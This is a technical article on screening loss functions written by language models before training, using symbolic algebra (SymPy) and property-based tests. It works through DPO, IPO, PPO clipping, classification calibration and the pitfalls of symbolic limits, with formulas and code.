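# Symbolic and property-based testing of loss functions written by language models

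## Why loss functions written by language models are tested before training

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, step by step to reduce a quantity called the loss. The code that computes the loss is the loss function. For most of the history of machine learning, people designed loss functions by hand. More recently, several research groups have had language models write them as part of automated searches. Each search generates many candidates, trains a model with the promising ones, and uses the results to request better ones.

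Symbolic and property-based testing checks loss functions written by language models before anyone trains with them. Symbolic testing uses computer algebra, software that manipulates formulas exactly, to work out how a loss behaves over its whole range of inputs. Property-based testing runs the code on many random inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, for example that the loss must never rise as the model gets better at its task. These tests and some simpler ones make up the screening of a candidate, which is everything a search does to a loss function before using it in a training run.

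### Loss, gradient and automatic differentiation

A simple model might have one parameter, w, and multiply its input by w. If the input is 2, the correct output is 10 and w is 3, the model outputs 6 and the squared error loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, here 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. Training subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from w. If that fraction is one hundredth, w rises from 3 to 3.16, the model outputs 6.32 and the loss falls to about 13.5. A real model has billions of parameters and repeats the same step thousands of times.

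A training framework such as PyTorch computes those billions of slopes by automatic differentiation. It records each operation the code executes and multiplies the slopes of the operations together, working back from the last. The example has three operations (multiply by 2, subtract 10, square), whose slopes at w = 3 are 2, 1 and −8, and their product is −16, as before. The result is exact apart from rounding, but it is the gradient of the code that ran. If the code squares the wrong quantity, the framework computes the gradient of that incorrect loss, and training follows it without raising an error.

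### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The best-documented search of this kind concerns losses for teaching a language model which of two answers people like better. Each training example holds a prompt, an answer that a human rater preferred and an answer that the rater rejected. The model under training starts as a copy of a reference model, which stays fixed. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, write the central quantity as the log-ratio difference:

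ρ = log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability the trained model gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability the reference model gives to it. So ρ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and after some training the trained model gives them −36 and −44. The preferred answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, so ρ = 4 − (−6) = 10. At the start of training the two models are identical, so ρ = 0 for every pair.

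Many preference losses depend on ρ only through x = βρ, where β is a scale that the experimenter sets. It comes from a penalty on drifting away from the reference model, and a larger β stands for a heavier penalty. Lu and colleagues kept β at 0.05 throughout their search, which makes x = 0.5 in the example. The standard hand-designed choice is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023:

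DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−x))

The loss log(1 + exp(−x)) equals log 2, about 0.693, at x = 0 and falls to 0.474 at x = 0.5. Its slope with respect to x is −1/(1 + exp(x)), which is negative everywhere, so training always pushes x up. The push weakens as x increases. At x = −3, where the model has moved the wrong way on a pair, the slope is about −0.95. By x = 3 it is about −0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training.

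Other curves can be used in place of this one. The curve max(0, 1 − x) gives the loss of a method called SLiC, and (x − 1)² gives the loss of another method, IPO. A search over preference losses is largely a search over such curves, though a language model can also write code for more unusual losses.

### The search loop

The system prompt that Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 describes the task and specifies the interface, a Python function that takes four sets of log-probabilities (from the trained and reference models, for the preferred and rejected answers) and returns losses. It also includes the DPO loss as an example. The next message lists established losses as code, with their scores. GPT-4 replies with a short rationale, a name for its new loss and the code.

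A unit test, a small automatic check, then runs the code on dummy inputs. If the code fails, the search sends back the error text and requests another candidate. If it passes, the search trains a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss and tests it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. The score goes back into the conversation with a request for the next proposal. The group evaluated about 100 losses this way and singled out a blend of logistic and exponential terms, which they named DiscoPOP.

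In their printed log, the unit test stopped four of the first 18 proposals. The other 14 went to training, and one of them beat the DPO loss's score of 7.8875. Most of the rest worked but scored slightly lower. The score is too coarse to measure small differences reliably, since two models trained with the same DPO loss scored 7.888 and 7.810. Screening is meant to reject candidates that could not have worked, not to predict differences that small.

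### What a candidate costs

Each training run in the 2024 search took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 4 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). Excluding grading, 100 candidates would take roughly 400 GPU-hours, a small amount of compute by the field's standards.

Searches in 2026 have covered larger parts of the training procedure. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write whole update rules for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. These update rules include the loss and any auxiliary networks and internal state. Each candidate was trained 25 times, on five tasks with five random seeds each. One generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four A100s, or 120 GPU-hours, and a search ran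 for ten generations. They say this computing time limited how far they could search.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate. The system it describes rewrites five components of a reinforcement learning program, two of which are loss functions. Training all 230 candidates from one search to full length would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, or about 5.8 per candidate. Giving most candidates only a short first run reduced the total to about 87 GPU-hours. A test before training saves much less in this setting than the full-length estimate suggests, because the short run takes around ten minutes.

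*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that develops variants of GRPO, a method for training language models that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. POISE evaluated 64 algorithms, GRPO and 63 variants, each with a complete training run on eight A100s. More than half the variants scored below GRPO's overall 47.8, and the worst scored 14.1. Xia, Zhang and colleagues don't report GPU-hours per candidate, but they too say that cost limited how many they could try. For searches over training algorithms more generally, *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) puts a complete discovery run at hundreds of GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and thousands for language model pretraining.

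Testing a loss function first avoids wasted training runs, and a training run is also an unreliable way to find a bug. Li and colleagues trained the same program on a robotic pick-and-place task with three random seeds and got returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Someone who saw only the first return could easily conclude that the code was broken. A direct test of the loss function doesn't depend on how a training run happens to turn out, because it checks the code itself. *AutoPref* (2026), a search for preference losses that train networks to solve combinatorial optimization problems, describes the steps of its loop as propose, check, train and select, in that order.

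### Three kinds of fault

**The formula is wrong.** The code runs, but minimizing the function it computes does not teach the model what it should learn. The log of Lu and colleagues contains an example. GPT-4 proposed a version of the DPO loss with label smoothing, which trains the model to be, say, 90% sure of the preferred answer instead of fully sure. The first attempt failed the unit test because it averaged its result into a single number rather than returning one loss per pair. The second attempt returned the right output shape and passed.

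The corrected code also pushed the model in the wrong direction. It averages two terms with slopes σ(x) − 0.9 and σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the slope of the whole loss is σ(x) − 0.45. At the start of training, x = 0 and σ(x) = 0.5, which makes the slope +0.05. The loss therefore rises as the model comes to favor the preferred answer, and it is lowest at x ≈ −0.2, where the model slightly favors the rejected one. The first attempt, which failed the test, had a slope of −0.425 at the same point and would have pushed the model in the right direction. The corrected version scored 6.425, the lowest of the 14. GPT-4's next message blamed the idea of label smoothing for the low score, and the search moved on, so the bug led to a wrong conclusion as well as wasting 4 GPU-hours.

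The second-lowest score in that stretch of the log, 7.331, belongs to a loss with a different defect. Its code multiplies a logistic loss by the average distance between the log-probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. When training begins, the two models agree, so this distance is zero. The loss is then at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so in exact arithmetic training would never change the model.

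Both defects are visible from the slope of the loss at the starting point. To find them, a tester must write down a property, such as "at x = 0 the loss falls as x rises", and then either derive the slope with computer algebra or search for a violation with random inputs. The 2024 unit test evidently checked shapes and undefined values. Checking the sign of the gradient would have caught the reversed loss, and checking for a zero gradient would have caught the other defect.

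The code for a loss function can differ from the intended formula, even when the formula is sound. Lu and colleagues intended ρ to be multiplied by β before any other operation was applied to it. Five of the seven discovered losses they catalogued did not do this, and one of the five contained no β at all, so raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 would have had no effect on it. The search used only β = 0.05, so it could not have exposed these faults. Lu and colleagues rewrote the code before running experiments at other settings. A test for this kind of fault derives the gradient from the intended formula and compares it, at many inputs and several values of β, with the gradient that automatic differentiation gets from the code.

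A loss function can fail numerically even when its code matches its formula, because computers store numbers with limited range and precision. Training in the 2024 search used bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. One of the catalogued losses averages the DPO loss with exp(−x), which exceeds that limit once x drops below about −88.7. The value then overflows and is stored as infinity. If a later step multiplies that infinity by zero, the result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the gradient into the parameters and makes the model unusable.

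Whether this overflow occurs depends on β. At β = 0.05, a pair would need a ρ below about −1,770 to trigger it, while at β = 5 a ρ of −18 is enough. A loss can therefore work throughout a search and fail once someone changes β. Lu and colleagues saw a similar collapse with the DiscoPOP loss in a movie-review experiment. At β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked, then read zero while the model's outputs turned to NaN. They suspected a large gradient and suggested capping it, but did not trace the cause. Computer algebra cannot detect such failures because it works with exact numbers. Finding them requires running the code in the number format that training will use, on inputs extreme enough to break it.

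## Writing down what the loss must do

A prompt can ask a language model for a loss that teaches another model to favor preferred answers, but a program can check that request only after it is restated as a property. A property specifies the valid inputs, a quantity to compute from them and a comparison that must always hold. Here f(x) is the loss on one preference pair, with x = βρ as before, and f′(x) is its slope. The requirement that the loss reward progress toward favoring the preferred answer then becomes f(a) ≥ f(b) for all numbers a < b. A single pair of numbers that violates this inequality shows that the loss lacks the property.

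### Properties of the curve

A loss has a **lower bound** if some fixed number m satisfies f(x) ≥ m for every x. Without one, training can keep reducing the loss forever on pairs the model already ranks correctly. For example, f(x) = −x has no lower bound, and its gradient is as large for a pair at x = 100 as for one at x = −100. The DPO loss is the logarithm of a number greater than 1, so m = 0 is a lower bound.

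**Monotonicity** is the inequality above, and for a smooth curve it means f′(x) ≤ 0 everywhere. The DPO loss satisfies this because its slope is always negative. IPO's squared loss, (x − 1)², violates it because its slope, 2(x − 1), is positive when x > 1. The loss rises from 0 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 3, so training pulls a pair at x = 3 back toward x = 1.

The **gradient fades** if f′(x) approaches 0 as x grows, so that pairs the model handles well stop contributing to the updates. A test on finite inputs needs a threshold, for example a slope of magnitude less than 0.001 for every x above 10. The DPO slope at x = 10 is about −0.00005. The hinge loss of SLiC, max(0, 1 − x), has slope −1 up to x = 1 and exactly 0 after it. The curve max(0, −x) has the same shape, but its corner is at x = 0, where every pair starts training. PyTorch's relu function assigns slope 0 to that corner, so no pair produces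 a gradient at the start.

The **gradient is bounded** if there is a number G such that |f′(x)| ≤ G for every x. For DPO, G = 1. The exponential loss exp(−x) has no such bound. Its slope at x = −10 is about −22,000, so one badly ranked pair can outweigh all the others in its batch. The squared loss has no bound either, though its slope at x = −10 is only −22.

**Continuity** means that f(x + h) approaches f(x) as h shrinks to zero, so the loss can have corners but not jumps. PADLL, one of the losses that Lu and colleagues catalogued, multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when ρ is zero or more and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. As x rises through zero, the loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.62, which also breaks monotonicity. Automatic differentiation misses the jump, and the slopes on both sides of it are negative.

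### Properties that compare two runs

The remaining properties are metamorphic relations, which compare two runs of the same code. A loss **depends on β and ρ only through x** if multiplying β by any positive number and dividing ρ by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. A tester can test this by doubling β, halving ρ and comparing the loss before and after.

The IPO formula passes, but a common way of coding it does not. In the model library of Cerebras, an AI chip maker, the IPO loss is (ρ − 1/(2β))², which equals (x − ½)²/β². At ρ = 0, where x = 0 for any β, this loss is 25 for β = 0.1 and 6.25 for β = 0.2. Its minimum is also at x = ½ instead of x = 1. With β = 0.1, its slope with respect to ρ at the start of training is −10, compared with −0.2 for (x − 1)². Both versions are reasonable losses, but a learning rate that suits one could be much too large or too small for the other.

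A loss is **indifferent to batch order** if shuffling the pairs leaves the average loss unchanged, apart from rounding. The comparison should use the average because some legitimate losses rearrange their inputs. For example, AOT, a loss listed in the documentation of Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer*, sorts values across the batch, so its outputs may not stay in the order of the pairs.

Order invariance is a weaker requirement than independence, which requires that each pair's loss not depend on the other pairs. In GRPO, for example, an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage as the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, an answer with reward 1 has an advantage of +1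 if the other answer has reward 0, and −1 if the other has reward 5. A test that shuffles the answers must therefore keep each group together, or it will report a fault that isn't there.

### Hand-designed losses under the same tests

GRPO takes its loss from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and that loss uses different variables. The ratio r is a token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The advantage A is positive if the token should become more likely and negative if it should become less likely. The loss is

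−min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip forces r into the stated range and ε is usually 0.2. Take A = −1. At r = 0.5, the two terms are −0.5 and −0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and stays flat as r falls further. At r = 10 they are −10 and −1.2, so the loss is 10, and it grows without limit as r grows.

The DPO loss has no upper limit either, since it keeps rising as x falls, but the two losses differ in slope. The PPO slope here, with respect to the token's log-probability, is r times the size of A, so it is ten times as large at r = 10 as at r = 1. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, checked the four combinations of positive or negative A with r above or below 1 and found that only a negative A with a growing r is unbounded. They cap r at 1.2 in this case and remove the min. Both changes are necessary. If the min stays, it compares −10 with −1.2 and picks −10 again,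 so the cap has no effect. A language model could easily write a version that adds the cap but keeps the min, and a test for bounded gradients would catch the mistake.

The table also includes the exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses from older work on classification, which *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) turned into preference losses. Two more rows are variants of DPO for data in which raters mislabel 10% of the pairs. All the formulas are continuous and unaffected by batch order, and every preference loss depends on β and ρ only through x, so the table omits columns for these properties.

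| Loss | Formula | Lower bound | Never rises with x | Gradient fades | Gradient bounded | f′(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) | yes | yes | yes | yes, by 1 | −0.5 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − x) | yes | yes | yes, zero past x = 1 | yes, by 1 | −1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (x − 1)² | yes | no, rises past x = 1 | no | no | −2 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − x)² | yes | yes | yes, zero past x = 1 | no | −2 |
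| Exponential | exp(−x) | yes | yes | yes | no | −1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(x))² | yes | yes | yes | yes, by 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) + 0.1x | yes | no, rises past x ≈ 2.2 | no, tends to +0.1 | yes, by 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Robust DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) − 0.125x | no | yes | no, tends to −0.125 | yes, by 1.125 | −0.625 |
| PPO, clipped | −min(rA, clip(r)A) | yes, for a fixed A | yes, if "better" follows the sign of A | yes, zero past the clip | no, when A is negative | correct sign at r = 1 |

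### Rejecting and reporting

Every loss in the table has been used to train working models. If one of them breaks a property, a search that requires that property would have rejected a good loss.

The robust DPO row rules out rejection for lacking a lower bound. Suppose raters flip a fraction ε of the labels, and let L be a loss whose average over those flips equals the DPO loss f on the true label. Then (1 − ε)L(x) + εL(−x) = f(x), which gives

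L(x) = [(1 − ε)f(x) − εf(−x)] / (1 − 2ε)

Since f(−x) = f(x) + x for the DPO loss, this simplifies to f(x) − εx/(1 − 2ε), or f(x) − 0.125x at ε = 0.1. The last term falls without limit as x rises. The robust loss still beat both DPO and the label-smoothed version in the experiments in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), one of which trained Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4 as the judge.

Filtering preference losses for monotonicity and a fading gradient would remove IPO, whose upward turn is deliberate, although these look like safer grounds for rejection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used both filters in *Loss Function Discovery for Object Detection via Convergence-Simulation Driven Search*. Tang and colleagues illustrate the purpose of IPO's upward turn with a toy problem of three possible answers, where the first always beats the other two. At β = 1, the DPO, exponential and Savage losses drove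 the model to give the first answer every time. The squared, hinge and truncated quadratic losses kept it closer to the reference model, which chose among the three at random.

On a summarization task, the same group trained models with all six of these losses over a range of β. The best results were similar, although the squared and truncated quadratic losses did best near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10. The exponential loss did at least as well as the rest, despite its unbounded gradient. Liu and Chen also found that training without the bound missing from PPO gave most of the improvement they got with it. On three sets of competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 10.4% before training, 17.5% after training with ordinary GRPO, which lacks the bound, and 20.7% after training with their capped loss.

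Every loss in the table is continuous and depends on x alone, but some useful losses outside it are discontinuous or depend on more than x. PADLL, despite its jump, scored 7.941 on MT-Bench against 7.888 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark the search did not use, its answers beat GPT-4's 14.1% of the time, against 11.2% for DPO. Hugging Face offers a preference loss that divides by the number of tokens, so two pairs with equal x can have different losses if their answers differ in length.

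The evidence is less favorable for DBAQL, a loss that blends two curves in proportions set by the variance across the batch. It had the highest MT-Bench score in the catalog of Lu and colleagues, 7.978, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, was 11.4%, against 12.8% for DPO. This is a reason to flag dependence on the batch to readers of the results, but hardly enough to ban it.

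So a search should report these failures and let the candidate go on to training. The report can also guide the settings of the run: an unbounded gradient needs a cap on the size of updates, and a loss that depends on β in some other way needs a trial at more than one β. The report should also include the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)|, where f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Tang and colleagues show that near x = 0 a smooth convex loss behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by this ratio, which is 1 for the squared loss and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for DPO. A search that holds β at 0.05 for every candidate therefore compares losses at different effective strengths, and a good candidate may score badly because β doesn't suit it.

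Two remaining faults justify outright rejection. If shuffling the batch changes the average loss, the code has almost certainly mixed up its pairs. If the gradient is exactly zero for every pair at the start, training cannot begin. Every preference loss in the table has f′(0) < 0, but whether a slope of the wrong sign at x = 0 also justifies rejection depends on the shape of the rest of the curve.

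### Classification calibration

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Suppose a label favoring answer A over answer B is correct with probability η, and let x measure how far the model has moved toward A. The pair contributes f(x) when the label favors A and f(−x) when it favors B, so its average loss is

C(x) = ηf(x) + (1 − η)f(−x)

If η is above one half, C should be lowest at a positive x. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) define a strict version of this condition, called classification calibration. For every η other than one half, the lowest value C can approach with x at zero or on the wrong side of zero must be higher than the lowest value C can approach with any x. At η = 0.7, the minimum lies at x = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for DPO, at 2η − 1 = 0.4 for the squared loss and at 1 for the hinge loss. All three losses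 move the model toward A, but by different amounts.

A convex loss, one whose slope never decreases as x rises, is calibrated if its slope at zero is negative. The slope of C at zero is ηf′(0) − (1 − η)f′(0) = (2η − 1)f′(0), which is negative when η > ½ and f′(0) < 0. C is also convex, so its slope is negative at every x below zero too. C therefore keeps falling until somewhere past zero, and its lowest point must be on the positive side. Bartlett and colleagues also prove the converse, that a convex loss is calibrated only if it has a slope at zero and that slope is negative. The reversed label-smoothing candidate from the 2024 search is convex and has a positive slope at zero, so it can be rejected.

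The requirement that the loss have a slope at zero matters, as an example from Bartlett and colleagues shows. Their loss equals exp(−2x) up to zero and exp(−x) after it. It is convex and always falling, but it has a corner at zero. For any η between ½ and ⅔, C is lowest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing from a pair on which 60% of raters agree. At η = 0.8 the minimum moves to about 0.23. Such a loss makes no use of the less certain labels, but it never trains the model toward the wrong preference, so reporting it seems more fitting than rejecting it.

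If f is not convex, f′(0) describes its behavior only near zero. Liu and colleagues included the sine function among their search's building blocks, so a search could produce f(x) = 2 − sin x. This function has f′(0) = −1, as required, but C(x) = 2 − (2η − 1) sin x is as low at x ≈ −4.7 as at x ≈ 1.6. Training from x = 0 would increase x toward 1.6, while a pair that had fallen to x = −2 would continue down to −4.7.

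Checking only the sign of f′(0) can also reject a calibrated loss. If f rises briefly around zero and then falls steeply, f′(0) has the wrong sign, but the minimizer of C can still be positive for every η above one half, which makes the loss calibrated. Language models do write non-convex losses, and Lu and colleagues note that DiscoPOP is one. For such a loss, a positive f′(0) is a reason to examine the whole curve before rejecting it.

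*A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (Lin, 2001) gives a condition that often shortens that examination. If f(x) < f(−x) for every positive x, and f has a nonzero slope at zero, then any lowest point of C has the correct sign. This follows from C(x) − C(−x) = (2η − 1)(f(x) − f(−x)), which makes C higher at −x than at x for every positive x when η > 1/2. The condition does not require convexity, and a program can test it by comparing f(x) with f(−x). The squared loss passes even though it rises for x > 1, because (x − 1)² is below (x + 1)² for every positive x. The Savage loss also passes. Tang and colleagues list it as convex, but it is not, since its slope is steepest near x = −0.7 and flattens on both sides. Any loss that never rises and has f′(0) < 0 passes, so checking these two properties is a quick way to accept a candidate.

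Lin's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a non-convex candidate that fails it needs the full calculation. The program evaluates C over a wide range of x, for η from just above one half to just below one, and records the x where C is lowest. If that x is negative for any η, the loss rewards the model for preferring the worse answer, and the search can reject it.

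## Deriving gradients and limits with computer algebra

A person can work out the slope and limits of one hand-designed loss on paper, but a search that produces hundreds of candidates needs a program to do it. The program turns each candidate's code into a formula f(x), differentiates it, finds where the slope changes sign, takes the limits of the slope at both ends of the number line, and expands the loss around x = 0, where training starts. The result covers every real x, which testing random inputs cannot do. The examples below use SymPy, an open-source computer algebra library for Python.

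### From code to formula

The simplest way to get a formula is to write it out by hand from the code, but people make mistakes. Lu and colleagues printed both code and a formula for each of their seven discovered losses, and at least three of the formulas disagree with the code in ways unrelated to β. The code for AQL, a blend of the logistic and hinge losses, averages ρ over the batch and then applies σ, while the formula applies σ before averaging. For ρ values of 0 and 4, the code gives 0.88 and the formula gives 0.74. A misplaced bracket changes the formula for a related loss, AQFL. In the appendix's formula for DiscoPOP, an extra minus sign turns exp(−x) into exp(x), so a loss with that formula would grow without limit as the model improved.

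A tracing tool avoids copying errors. It runs the code once on example inputs, records each operation and produces a graph that a short program can convert into a formula. But *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graph may hold only the operations from that one run. If a candidate contains a Python "if" that tests whether the batch average is positive, a trace made with a positive average will lack the other branch, and nothing in the graph will show that it is missing.

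The third option is to run the candidate on symbols instead of numbers. PyTorch's functions don't accept SymPy symbols, so the tester supplies stand-ins. The code below does this for CELL, a loss from the 2024 search, which averages the DPO loss with exp(−x). The variable `source` holds CELL's code exactly as GPT-4 wrote it.

```python
from sympy import *
from types import SimpleNamespace as NS

x, pc, pr, rc, rr = symbols('x pc pr rc rr', real=True)
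beta = symbols('beta', positive=True)

torch = NS(exp=exp, FloatTensor=None)
F = NS(logsigmoid=lambda z: -log(1 + exp(-z)))

exec(source)        # defines combined_exp_logistic_loss
raw = combined_exp_logistic_loss(NS(beta=beta), pc, pr, rc, rr)
h = nsimplify(raw.subs(pc, x/beta + pr + rc - rr))
# h is log(1 + exp(-x))/2 + exp(-x)/2
```

The four symbols from `pc` to `rr` are the log-probabilities of the preferred (chosen) and rejected answers under the trained and reference models. The last line of code replaces `pc` with the value that makes βρ equal to x, and turns the decimal 0.5 into the exact fraction ½. It also tests whether the loss depends on β and ρ only through x, which is proved here because only x remains in the result. A loss that applies β in the wrong place, as five of the seven discovered losses did, would leave β in the formula.

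Two of the seven candidates import PyTorch's functions inside the loss function, which would replace the stand-in `F` with the real library, so the tester has to delete that line first. An "if" on a symbol makes SymPy raise an error, since it cannot determine whether the condition is true. The error is better than a trace with a missing branch because it shows the tester that the branch exists.

The declarations `real=True` and `positive=True` also affect which simplifications and limits SymPy can compute. SymPy applies a simplification only if it holds for every value the assumptions allow, and by default a symbol can be any complex number. The rule log(exp(x)) = x fails for some complex numbers, so SymPy will not use it until the tester declares x to be real. As ρ grows, exp(−βρ) goes to zero if β is positive and to infinity if β is negative, so SymPy cannot determine the limit until the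 tester declares the sign of β.

### The DPO loss in full

The DPO loss is the logarithm of u = 1 + exp(−x). The derivative of log u is 1/u, and the derivative of u is −exp(−x), so the chain rule gives a slope of −exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x)). Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(x) gives

f′(x) = −1/(1 + exp(x))

SymPy gets the same result and the remaining facts in a few lines:

```python
f = log(1 + exp(-x))
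g = simplify(diff(f, x))   # -1/(exp(x) + 1)
g.is_negative              # True
g.subs(x, 0)               # -1/2
limit(g, x, oo)            # 0
limit(g, x, -oo)           # -1
series(f, x, 0, 3)         # log(2) - x/2 + x**2/8 + O(x**3)
```

The `is_negative` result proves that the loss is monotone, and the limit of 0 proves that the gradient approaches zero at that end. The gradient is also bounded, because it is continuous and has finite limits at both ends. Doubling the coefficient of x² in the series gives f″(0) = 0.25.

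For the DPO loss, `is_negative` is enough to determine the sign of the slope. If a loss turns upward somewhere, finding that point requires solving f′(x) = 0. The label-smoothed version has slope −1/(1 + exp(x)) + 0.1, which is zero at x = log 9 ≈ 2.2. Testing one value on each side of this root gives the slope's sign on that whole side: the slope is −0.4 at x = 0 and about +0.05 at x = 3. This works only if the slope is continuous and the solver has found every root. For many machine-written blended losses, including DiscoPOP, f′(x) = 0 has no closed-form solution.

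### An equal blend of logistic and exponential losses

Differentiating the formula for CELL gives

h′(x) = −½ [1/(1 + exp(x)) + exp(−x)]

Both terms in the brackets are positive, so the slope is negative everywhere. It is −0.75 at x = 0. As x grows, it approaches 0, much like the DPO slope. Unlike the DPO slope, it has no lower bound as x decreases, because exp(−x) grows without limit, and SymPy returns `-oo` (minus infinity) for the limit. The slope is about −75 at x = −5 and −11,000 at x = −10. With the search's β of 0.05, x = −10 corresponds to ρ = −200.

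The expansion around zero has a linear term of −¾x and a quadratic term of 5x²/16. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is therefore 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for DPO. By the rule of Tang and colleagues, CELL at β = 0.05 behaves near the start of training like DPO at β ≈ 0.083.

The model still learned despite the unbounded slope. Lu and colleagues report that the model trained with CELL scored 7.925 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO, but had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 10.3% compared with 11.2%.

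### How software finds a limit

SymPy's limits rest on an algorithm that Gruntz (1996), in *On Computing Limits in a Symbolic Manipulation System*, set out in his doctoral thesis. It first converts every limit into one where the variable goes to infinity. For the slope of CELL as x falls, it sets x = −t and lets t grow:

−½ [1/(1 + exp(−t)) + exp(t)]

Next it looks for the part of the expression that changes fastest. Diofant's *The Gruntz Algorithm*, from the manual of another Python algebra library, gives the exact rule: f dominates g if log|f| / log|g| goes to plus or minus infinity. For exp(t) and t this ratio is t/log t, which does go to infinity, so exp(t) dominates t. For exp(t) and exp(−t) it is −1, so they belong to the same class. The algorithm picks a member of the fastest class that shrinks to zero, here ω = exp(−t), and rewrites the expression as a series in ω:

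−½ [1/(1 + ω) + 1/ω] = −½ [1/ω + 1 − ω + …]

As ω shrinks to zero, the term with the lowest power of ω decides the limit. Here that term is −½ × 1/ω, so the limit is minus infinity. The DPO slope becomes −1/(1 + ω) = −1 + ω − …, whose first term is −1, so its limit is −1. Sometimes the first term still contains t. As x falls, the DPO loss is log(1 + exp(t)), which expands to t + ω − …, so the algorithm starts again on t alone and gets infinity.

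All of this depends on knowing which coefficients are zero. For example, log(1 + exp(x)) − log(1 + exp(−x)) − x is zero for every x, because 1 + exp(x) = exp(x) × (1 + exp(−x)). If a candidate contained this expression in a form the program didn't recognize as zero, a search for the first nonzero term of the expression's series would find only zeros and could run forever unless it had another stopping condition.

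In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it is zero everywhere. The class contains expressions built from rational numbers, π, log 2 and a variable by addition, multiplication and composition with the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. It follows that no program can reduce every expression in the class to a unique simplest form, because such a program could recognize every expression that is zero everywhere.

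Few preference losses contain a sine, and Richardson's theorem doesn't settle what is possible for exponentials and logarithms alone. But software for that narrower class also relies on heuristics to recognize zeros. SciML's *SymbolicLimits.jl*, a Julia package, returns each limit with the assumptions it made. The user-facing function for these limits, SciML's *Symbolic Limits*, may occasionally return a wrong answer, according to its developers. In SymPy, ordinary bugs are probably the more common problem. According to a note in its source code, most failures of the algorithm come from the series expansion or the rewriting in ω.

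### What "unknown" means for a gate

A SymPy query such as `g.is_negative` returns True, False or None, where None means unknown. The query about the DPO slope returns None if x is not declared real. SymPy can also return None when the answer is clear to a person. For real x, `is_positive` returns True for (x − 1)² + 1 but None for the same polynomial written as x² − 2x + 2.

When SymPy cannot determine the sign of a slope, it returns None, which a Python "if" treats like False. A gate that accepts a candidate "if the slope is not positive" will therefore also accept every candidate whose slope SymPy cannot classify. A gate that rejects a candidate "unless the slope is negative" will reject all of them, including good ones. The gate should have a third outcome that sends a candidate on to numerical tests when SymPy returns None or the calculation exceeds its time limit.

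Computer algebra software can be wrong, so rejections also need checking. If it finds that a slope has the wrong sign over some range, the gate can compute the slope numerically from the original code at a point in that range and reject the candidate only if the sign is wrong there too.

### Code that resists translation

SymPy can represent PADLL as a piecewise function and differentiate each piece, but the derivatives do not reveal its jump at ρ = 0. To detect such jumps, the program must also compare the loss's left and right limits at every boundary between pieces.

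SymPy differentiates the clamp max(0, −x) using a step function that equals ½ at the corner, so it gives a slope of −½ at x = 0, where PyTorch gives 0. A symbolic check would therefore approve this loss, even though training that starts at x = 0 would never update the model. If a candidate limits x to the range from −10 to 10 before computing the DPO loss, its slope is zero below −10, and the worst-ranked pairs no longer affect training. Taking the limit of the slope as x goes to −∞ detects this clamp, because the limit is 0 instead of −1.

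**Batch means and variances.** DBAQL computes the variance V of ρ over the batch, gives the logistic loss a weight of σ(V) and gives the exponential loss the rest. Automatic differentiation also differentiates σ(V), so a derivation that treats it as a constant to get a formula in one variable can give the gradient the wrong sign. For example, in a batch of two pairs with ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, at β = 0.05, the full derivative of the summed loss with respect to the second ρ is about +0.10, so gradient descent lowers ρ further for the badly ranked pair. If the weight were constant, the derivative would be about −0.03 and gradient descent would raise that ρ.

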